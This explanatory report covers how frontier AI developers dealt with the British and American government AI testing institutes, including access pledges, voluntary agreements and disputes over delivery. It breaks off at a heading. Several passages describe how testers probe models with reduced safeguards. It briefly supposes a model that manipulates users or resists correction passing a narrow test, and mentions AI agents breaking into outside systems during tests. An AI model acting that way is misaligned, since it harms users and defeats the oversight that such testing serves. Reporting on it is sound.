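# What frontier AI developers asked of government AI testing institutes

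## What government testing institutes do and what a developer can ask of them

Government AI testing institutes are public bodies that examine the most capable AI models, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm and whether its safeguards work. The United States and the United Kingdom each set one up in 2023. Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model, so both depend on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This gives these companies unusual influence over how the testing works. Since 2023 they have asked for funding for the institutes, a basis in law, a narrower remit and, in some cases, compulsory tests of their own products.

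### Two institutes and their changing names

The British institute grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which has the same initials, and writers often call it UK AISI to distinguish it from its American counterpart. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the Prime Minister decided in July 2026 to divide up that department's work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

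The American institute was created as a result of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement science and technical standards. It was originally called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025 (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*) and shifted its focus towards competitiveness and foreign threats, but kept it within NIST.

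The body was renamed a second time in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes a presidential directive to drop the words "artificial intelligence", and by 12 October the press was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Firms' statements about it from June 2025 until this second renaming concern the body under its earlier name, CAISI.

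The center is still formally part of NIST, but it is less clear who directs it day to day. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to put three of the center's senior officials under two White House officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two unnamed former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader at the time.

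Neither body has power over the firms. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that UK AISI "is not a regulator" and counts the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe the institute as relying on the labs' goodwill. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that no law obliges anyone to listen to CAISI, including the companies and the rest of the federal government.

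Access that depends on a firm's goodwill can also end for reasons that have little to do with the firm. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. UK AISI wrote in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He did not name every model, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

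### How an evaluation runs

Before an evaluation, the developer and the institute sign an agreement. In August 2024 the US institute signed one memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for access to major new models before and after their public release. Governments particularly value testing before release, called pre-deployment evaluation, because there is still time to make changes. In May 2026 NIST announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the two older ones had been renegotiated. All of these agreements, like the British ones, are voluntary, so developers have no legal duty to give access. The terms are not always public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September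 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalized in August.

The developer next has to decide which version of the model to give the tester. The simplest option is access through the same chat window or programming interface that customers will use. If that version refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards worked, but not whether the model could have given a correct answer without them. This matters because somebody may well find a way around the safeguards after release. To measure what the model can do, the tester needs a version with reduced safeguards, which refuses less or runs without the filters that normally screen its output. Such a version is also more dangerous to share, which gives the developer a reason to be selective about who receives it.

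Some tests need a classified setting. Checking whether a model gives correct advice on a weapon requires knowing the correct advice, and governments keep much of that secret. Officials with security clearance can run the questions on secure premises and keep both questions and answers from leaking. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page, assigns the center itself only "unclassified evaluations". According to the page, the center also coordinates with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests, and the classified work presumably draws on them.

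The tests vary with the risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* explains that the institutes mostly test the underlying model, not the products that companies build from it. In an early account of its methods, the British AI Safety Institute wanted to know how much further a bad actor would get with a model than without it. Researchers call a study that measures this difference an uplift study. The comparison is important because a model that only repeats what a search engine would turn up adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. The same account describes evaluations of agents, which are systems that make longer plans, act with some independence and use tools such as web browsers.

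UK AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). MeriTalk reported that CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. These figures don't show which institute does more, because one counts models and the other counts evaluations.

After testing a model, the institute reports back to the developer. In 2024 the US institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan describes UK AISI's work similarly. There is some evidence that this advice reaches developers. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. This is at best suggestive about CAISI's work, because developers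 choose what to credit in their own documents. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

After testing, the developer usually decides whether to release the model. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that UK AISI can advise a firm to reduce a risk but cannot make it do so. The Commons committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's assessment differs from the company's.

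The US government evidently has ways to hold back a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. But this power belongs to officials outside CAISI. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripheral to these decisions, although it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the block. Test results are legally distinct from decisions to stop a release, and they appear to have had little to do with the decisions in this episode.

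### What each side gains

The government benefits mainly by learning early what a model can do. If a model is good at finding security holes, officials can find out in time to warn the people who run vulnerable systems. Narayan describes the benefit as an evidence base for government decisions, and CAISI describes it as a clear understanding of AI capabilities within government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit UK AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

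Government testing institutes help a developer with testing it cannot fully do alone. A developer can hire biologists and security engineers, but it cannot get access to classified knowledge about weapons or foreign intelligence services through hiring. NIST describes the arrangement as support for companies that want to evaluate their most capable models before deployment.

The developer also gains credibility. Wary customers and legislators give more weight to a government laboratory's tests than to the developer's own, even if the laboratory had no power to object. The developer can also gain influence over testing methods. The AI Security Institute says that its collaborations give it privileged access to developers' approaches and let it support their safety decisions, and working this closely presumably lets developers influence the institute too. A later law may adopt a measure of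 cyber risk that a firm helped to develop in a voluntary scheme.

American firms have another reason to like their institute. NIST's list of CAISI's tasks includes representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The office that examines the firms' models is therefore also supposed to argue the industry's side to foreign governments. This is an odd duty for an examiner, though one can defend it as ordinary trade policy.

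### Five questions for any request

"Strengthen the institute" can mean almost anything, so it helps to put the same questions to every proposal.

An institute that rests on executive action is easy to change. Trump revoked Biden's AI order within a week of returning to office, and although the US institute survived, an announcement was enough to change its name and purpose. Codification means that the legislature writes an institute and its tasks into a statute, so that a later administration cannot abolish it by order. Funding in the United States takes two steps. Authorization is a law that permits the government to spend a sum, and appropriation is the law that provides it. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million for CAISI, but the center would receive none of it without an appropriation, and its 2026 appropriation was $10 million. A firm that asks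 for an authorization is therefore asking for something useful, but it does not guarantee the full sum.

Codification does not have to bring any power over companies. An earlier British plan shows this well. As SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* recounts, the government meant to put AISI on a statutory footing in order to strengthen its voluntary role with developers. (It promised a consultation on binding rules for the firms at the same time, as a separate item. By November 2026 the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.)

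NIST has the American center concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These overlap with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. The British government's discussion paper before the 2023 summit took a broader view, covering misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems. A center confined to weapons and hacking could pass a model that manipulates its users or resists correction, because testing for those behaviors would be outside its remit.

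Testing rules can fall between fully voluntary and fully compulsory. The Great American AI Act, as drafted, would require frontier companies to have a licensed private auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Such an auditor is one kind of third-party assessor, an independent organisation that tests models or audits safety practice. Britain has kept testing voluntary, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the approach.

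After a bad test result, an institute might tell only the developer, publish the finding, or pass it to a body with a power to block, meaning legal authority to stop or reverse a release. What happens after a bad result is a separate question from whether testing is compulsory, though people tend to conflate the two. The Commons committee lists the missing power to demand access and the missing power to halt deployment as two gaps. Someone could consistently want a law that requires every developer to submit its models for testing but allows their release whatever the testers find.

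A firm that asks for a well-funded institute often wants preemption in return, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The draft bill that would authorize the $100 million also contained a preemption clause. Most Democrats found the clause too broad, which left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Firms may also want to deal with one government office instead of several, or to avoid duplicate tests.

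### Wanting a stronger institute without binding duties

The Associated Press reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. A firm can make a request like this and still oppose binding duties without contradicting itself, because funding the institute and establishing it in law change the institute at taxpayers' expense, while binding duties constrain the firm. A developer that values the expertise and credibility described above has good reason to want a better-staffed institute, which can provide both without the power to reject a model.

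Developers may also have motives other than self-interest. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should be an independent technical body but not a regulator, because regulatory power would threaten the trust placed in it. The idea is that engineers talk more freely to a colleague than to an inspector. This is a think tank's argument, but a developer could make the same one. A firm might also trust the testers but distrust the people who would act on the tests. Transformer describes the block on Mythos and Fable as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people the president listens to. Someone who read that account could reasonably favour more testing and still be nervous about a veto.

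Ritchie, however, argues that people who consider UK AISI sufficient protection misunderstand its purpose, because it could identify a serious risk and have no power to respond. It is also not obvious that regulators lose technical trust. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, for which one federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets the standards. The comparison is imperfect, because a car regulator can buy a car, while an AI tester has to get an unreleased model from its developer. The AI tester would therefore have more to lose if compulsion made firms less forthcoming.

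How much more a legal duty would achieve depends on whether firms would share less under it than they do now, and neither country has tried one. Britain has the further difficulty that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as the Commons committee acknowledges. Even a law requiring access might not have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1 if the US government had told Anthropic to keep it in the United States.

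## The 2023 pledge of model access to the British government and the disputes over delivery

The British institute's access to unreleased models goes back to AI firms' promise, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in June 2023. People have argued since early 2024 about whether the firms kept it. Much of the disagreement arises because Sunak described the promise in stronger terms than the firms accepted in the only testing statement they joined that year.

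### The pledge of June 2023

Sunak seems to have obtained the promise in person. According to a TIME feature, he met company leaders, invited them to a summit planned for that November, and got each of them to agree to give his government prerelease access to their latest models. The testing would be done by a taskforce of British officials, which the government had set up a month earlier and modeled on its Covid-19 vaccine unit.

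The public version was vaguer. Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said this would help build better evaluations and improve understanding of the systems' opportunities and risks. The rest of the speech was mostly about why technology companies should invest in Britain.

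The wording of the pledge is ambiguous. "Early" access most naturally means access before release, but a tester who gets a model a week after launch, while academics wait for months, arguably has early access too. "Priority" is weaker still, since a tester can have priority access to a model that is already public. Sunak said "or", so a firm could provide one and not the other. He also didn't say which models he meant, or whether officials would get a version with reduced safeguards. The purpose he gave was partly research, so a firm could have done roughly what he described by lending the taskforce an existing model to practise on, without letting anyone examine its next product.

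The wording was also Sunak's own, and he quoted none of the companies. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) still said it was unclear what they had pledged to share. Later accounts are more definite. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that before the November summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily committed to give the British testing institute pre-release access to their latest advanced models. If the firms agreed to that, releasing a major model without showing it to British testers first would break the agreement. But TIME describes a private conversation, which would be hard to hold a company to.

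### The Bletchley testing statement

The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 was a chance to put the terms in writing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a statement on testing made on the second day by a group of governments, including the American and British ones, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

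The statement is clearer about timing than the June pledge. The participants acknowledged that it is critical to assess the risks of new models rigorously "before and after they are deployed". But they set no lead time, so starting tests two days before deployment would count, even if a serious test of biological or cyber capabilities takes weeks. They said tests should cover potentially harmful capabilities in areas such as national security and public safety, without specifying what kind of access a tester needs.

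The statement committed the firms to very little. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, but no company undertook to hand a model to an outside tester. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations happen, and they planned to invest in public testing and share results with each other. The only commitment with a date was for the new British institute, which was to have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

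The governments' role in external evaluations covers models "developed within their countries", a qualification that mattered a good deal later. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American. On a strict reading, the US government was therefore responsible for arranging outside tests of their models, with Britain helping "as appropriate". The participants did preserve every government's right to protect its own citizens from models in use in its country, but that is different from a right to see the models before launch. An American firm that dealt with its own government first would have acted consistently with the statement.

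Sunak presented the statement as much stronger than it was. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models, a phrase that does not appear in the statement. A UK government press release was closer to the text, describing a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for the safety of frontier models. Someone who had heard only the speech could reasonably believe that Britain would see every important model before the public did.

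### Complaints from both sides in 2024

The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that the firms that had signed up wanted the British tests to go faster and wanted to know more about them. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), which relays the report, cites people familiar with the process as saying the companies had asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault.

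These were fair questions, because a developer planning a launch against competitors needs to know whether a test takes one week or eight, and whether a bad result means a private email or a demand to postpone. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* reports that the government said it would share findings "as appropriate" and would expect developers to act on any risks before launching. That expectation is close to a condition of release, but the Bletchley participants had not agreed to such a condition and the government could not enforce it. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

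The institute reported that month that it had started pre-deployment testing of advanced systems, according to Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). In April, however, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before deployment, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, summarised the report in its newsletter and concluded that the commitments seemed to have fallen through. It pointed to Anthropic's release of Claude 3, which it described as the most powerful publicly available language model.

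The accusation is weakest against Meta. Sunak had not named Meta in June 2023, and the Bletchley statement, which Meta did join, contains no promise of access. Meta therefore disappointed the expectations that Sunak had raised, but it is hard to find a public undertaking that it broke. (In terms of safety, Meta's absence may have been the most worrying. It was publishing models that anyone could download and copy, and a fault that testers find after such a release is very hard to take back.)

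OpenAI and Anthropic are in a more awkward position because Sunak had named both. They could still argue that "priority access" for "research and safety purposes" never meant a test before every release. The public wording just about supports that reading, but TIME's account of the private meeting does not. If the company leaders did agree to prerelease access to their latest models, the firms failed to provide it in early 2024.

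The evidence for Politico's April report is also hard to weigh because unreleased models are trade secrets. A company that had shown one to British officials might have been unwilling to say so, and the officials would have had to keep quiet as well. The institute's claim in February that testing had begun is compatible with Politico's account, since the models could all have come from Google DeepMind, but also with a little more sharing than Politico found.

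Access improved within months. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute had tested 16 models by November, including one from OpenAI. Officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". This explanation is flattering to the institute, but it may well be partly true. The count does not separate tests before release from tests afterwards. In late 2024, however, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. By the end of the year, therefore, two of the three firms that Politico had criticised were giving the kind of access that Sunak had described.

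### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute concerned Google DeepMind, the one firm that had come out of the Politico report well. By this time there was a more exact promise to measure it against. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. (Press accounts of the dispute date the summit to February, which is a mistake.)

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a page by a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, quotes the two relevant commitments. Under commitment I, a developer assesses a frontier model's risks before deploying it and considers results from external evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, it explains how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks. A developer could therefore leave governments out entirely without breaking either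 commitment, as long as it said so.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model entered full production. She said Google had already run safety tests. TIME noted that Google had offered the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, just days before her statement.

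The British institute's part in the testing was harder to establish. According to PauseAI, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about it in April, although a spokesperson said that the model had been tested before release. The first model card, published on 16 April, did not mention external testing. On 28 April Google replaced it with a longer document that credited "third-party external testers" without naming any. PauseAI found no testers named in later technical reports, up to June.

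On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each release, with the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

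Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". When TIME asked about the timing, Google said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

The best-supported complaint against Google is about disclosure, and of all the episodes since 2023, this one comes closest to a plainly broken promise. Google would not say whether governments had been involved, even when reporters asked, and PauseAI calls this an explicit violation of commitment VIII. Google could point out that the commitment, as PauseAI quotes it, has no deadline, and that the company did eventually tell TIME. But the explanation came five months after the release, and only under pressure from a parliamentary letter, which defeats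 the purpose of a commitment to explain.

The complaint about the missing model card depends on what counts as a release. Google had also agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, and Fortune (2025) judged that this pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's only defence was that the model was "experimental". The parliamentarians answered that this label does not remove a company's safety obligations when the model is open to the public. They seem to be right, because otherwise a developer could make a model available to hundreds of millions of people and still postpone every obligation that begins at deployment for as long as it liked.

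The British institute's late access is probably the most serious matter for safety, but it is also the hardest to call a breach. The Seoul commitments leave government involvement up to the developer. Late access would satisfy the June 2023 pledge if "priority" access is enough. Only Sunak's speech at Bletchley, which Google did not write, clearly rules it out.

Other companies were late too. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after launching the tool. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, said his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

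### The memoranda of 2025

The government had opportunities to tighten the terms in 2025, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three firms Sunak had named in his June 2023 speech. The memoranda are not legally binding and deal mainly with economic growth and the use of AI in public services.

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The two sides agreed to continue their research collaboration through the AI Security Institute, but the memorandum contains nothing about access to models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. It commits both sides to improving the understanding of security risks, which "may include" a new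 programme for sharing technical information. A possible programme is less than Sunak had announced two years earlier. OpenAI (2025) presented the deal as a partnership to deliver "AI-driven growth".

Google DeepMind's memorandum came in December, after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and is the only one of the three with an explicit access clause. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models" for the memorandum's 36-month term. The clause keeps the word "priority" from Sunak's phrase but omits "early". Google could therefore share a model just after its public release, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and still comply with the wording.

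Google DeepMind describes the relationship more warmly. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company has tested its most capable models with the institute since November 2023. They present the new agreement as a step beyond testing into joint research on topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and models that harm their users' wellbeing while technically following instructions. The company will share its models, data and ideas for this work. The offer is broader than anything in the 2023 texts, but it still sets no deadline for giving the institute each new model.

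The government had reason to accept such loose terms because it was negotiating over much more than tests. The OpenAI memorandum also raises the company's possible participation in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for AI infrastructure, and the Google memorandum raises a "Gemini for Government" offer. All three memoranda contain assurances that they do not affect procurement, but a department that hopes for a firm's investment and may buy its products is in a weak position to complain about a late test. Relations between senior figures have also been friendly. Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that his government had introduced policies that could be seen as beneficial to such a company.

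### Delivery from one model to the next

Some developers gave good access even though the written terms were weak. In October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had worked voluntarily with the British and American institutes to test and strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* connects this with an earlier update from the British institute about "deep system access" that developers had provided. Such access goes well beyond what a customer gets, and no public text from 2023 had required it.

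Transformer also noted UK AISI findings in the 2026 safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Developers usually publish these documents, often called system cards, when they release a model, so the findings suggest that the institute had the models before release. This inference is uncertain because a company can revise a card weeks later, as happened with Gemini. The findings' inclusion also does not establish how long the testers had or whether the developer fixed what they found.

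In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, and the institute had to wait. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that its testing had resumed by 12 October, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that it again had access to major American models before their release. The British government said that this followed work with both the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The gap shows how little a promise from an American company is worth to Britain if Washington objects, though it would be unfair to count it as the firms' failure to honour a promise. The Bletchley wording about models "developed within their countries" had left open the possibility of such an objection.

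| Model | Access by UK AISI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (2024) | None before release | Politico's report, as the Center for AI Safety summarises it |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) | Before release | Joint tests with the US institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Only after release | Google's reply to TIME |
| GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable (2026) | Probably before release | Findings in the developers' documents, as Transformer reports |
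| Mythos 5.1 (2026) | None in September, unclear since | The institute's own letter |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Under test by 12 October | The AI minister's speech, as Infosecurity Magazine reports |

The table probably makes delivery look worse than it was, because it covers only a few of the models that the institute has tested and disputes attract more coverage than routine tests. Still, access varied from one model to the next. Google DeepMind gave early access in 2024 and late access in 2025, and Anthropic went from apparently no early access to a joint test within the same year. The firms seem to have arranged access separately for each release rather than treating it as a settled duty.

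### Labour's plan to make the commitments binding

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. During the campaign, Kyle said that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. A duty to share test results is narrower than a duty to hand over the model, but either would have taken the decision to share away from the firms.

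The Labour government never introduced the bill. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* noted in 2024 that the new government was proposing binding measures but had listed no AI bill in its programme. That November the institute's officials still expected legislation, which they thought would make it easier to bring in more companies. By February 2025 there were reports of a delay. A year into the government's term, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* observed that ministers had not even published a consultation. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, said again that summer that the government remained committed to AI legislation. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that month that there would be no bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital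 policy agenda but no AI bill* reported that the government's programme for 2026 did not contain one either.

According to TIME, Britain delayed the bill because it wanted to align itself with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. The firms may have welcomed or even encouraged this, but the government had its own motives for waiting, and there is little public evidence of what the firms told it about the bill.

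Ministers defended the voluntary system. In May 2026 an MP suggested that voluntary commitments through the institute were insufficient. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that regulations already apply to AI at the point of use, that new powers cover illegal content from chatbots, and that the institute had put Britain at the international frontier. None of these points concerns what a developer must do before releasing a model.

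The government began to move towards legislation that autumn, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Narayan, the AI minister, promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

Almost immediately afterwards, the government proposed something more concrete, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This was a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. As Smith describes it, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, and would let it test their platforms without their consent. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, had proposed his own amendments on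 statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government's clause still falls short of the manifesto, because it would allow testing but not require every developer to submit each model before release. Enforcing it against a company in California would also be a problem.

By mid-November the clause had evidently not become law, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed statutory access to models among the missing powers. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee instead wants a dedicated bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could delay or prohibit deployment. At the committee's hearings, developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee accepted this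 assurance but found that each company applies its own safety threshold and decides whether its own models meet it.

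## The 2024 agreements between the US institute, OpenAI and Anthropic

The American institute got clearer terms from developers than Sunak did. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first such agreements between the US government and AI companies. The two companies seem to have volunteered for different reasons.

### What the companies agreed to

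NIST describes access to "major new models" both before and after their public release, which is more definite than the "early or priority access" of 2023. A company that handed over a major model only after launching it, as Google did in Britain with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would clearly have broken these terms. The two sides also agreed to research together how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks.

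NIST's announcement omits most of the details that would matter in a dispute. It doesn't define a "major" model or set a minimum time for testing, so a developer could in principle launch a model only days after handing it over. It doesn't mention any power for the institute to delay a release, or any duty for developers to act on its suggestions. It also doesn't say whether the institute may publish its findings or how either side can end the arrangement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so presumably either side could simply withdraw.

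In June 2024, current and former researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that AI companies had "only weak obligations" to share information with governments and were unlikely to share it voluntarily. SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024) suggested that the agreements might placate the researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic had now volunteered to share information, which is some evidence against the researchers' prediction, but their obligations were about as weak as before.

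### Why they volunteered

Both companies gave reasons when the agreements were announced. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said that the institute had "wide expertise to rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", and that the work would help Anthropic find and reduce risks (FedScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). OpenAI's executives emphasized US leadership. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was important "for many reasons" that testing happen "at the national level", and that the US needed to continue to lead (quoted by SC Media). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the institute had a critical role in "defining U.S. leadership" (Waters, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*).

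Press statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company will pick its most presentable reason. But the difference between these statements fits what the two companies had been doing in the previous weeks.

NIST linked the agreements to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 and to Biden's executive order of October 2023. The commitments probably made the agreements easier to reach, since both firms had already made safety promises to the same administration. But they cannot explain much on their own, because FedScoop counted 16 companies that had made the commitments by August 2024, and only two of these signed a memorandum. FedScoop also noted that the memoranda go further than the commitments by allowing the government to review the models.

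The executive order is a weak explanation for the same reason. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* describes it as requiring companies to share test results for the most powerful models. A developer could meet that requirement by sending in a report, without giving the government access to the model, and the requirement applied to OpenAI's rivals too. A company that had to report its results anyway might have decided to let the government run some tests as well, but neither firm gave this as its reason. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the order's provisions "reinforced our existing practices", which doesn't suggest that it felt much pressure from them.

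#### Questions from the Senate

Senators put more specific pressure on OpenAI. On 22 July 2024 five of them, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and the treatment of employees. In the ninth, they asked whether OpenAI would commit to making "its next foundation model" available to US agencies for testing before deployment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). A footnote to this question cites a Politico article on Sunak and AI testing, apparently the one reporting that OpenAI and others had not given British testers early access. The senators therefore knew of the dispute in Britain and wanted a firmer promise for their own government.

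Kwon replied on 31 July, two weeks before the senators' deadline. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI had been working with the US institute on an agreement to provide early access to "our next foundation model". The senators had used this phrase in their question, so Altman was almost certainly answering them.

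The senators seem to have affected when and how OpenAI revealed the plan, but it is less clear that they caused the plan itself. Altman described talks that were already under way, without saying when they had begun. Nine days is also a short time to receive a hostile letter, decide to open a new model to the government and start negotiating the terms. Their questions may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out, but they don't explain Anthropic's decision, since the senators addressed the letter only to OpenAI.

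OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. Several senior safety staff had left, including Jan Leike, who said publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI had also been criticized for agreements that restricted what former employees could say. Schwartz argues in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that a government endorsement would help people trust OpenAI, and that OpenAI wouldn't want its competitors to get one first. This is plausible, but Schwartz is inferring a motive from the circumstances, and OpenAI did not describe the agreement this way.

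#### The California bill

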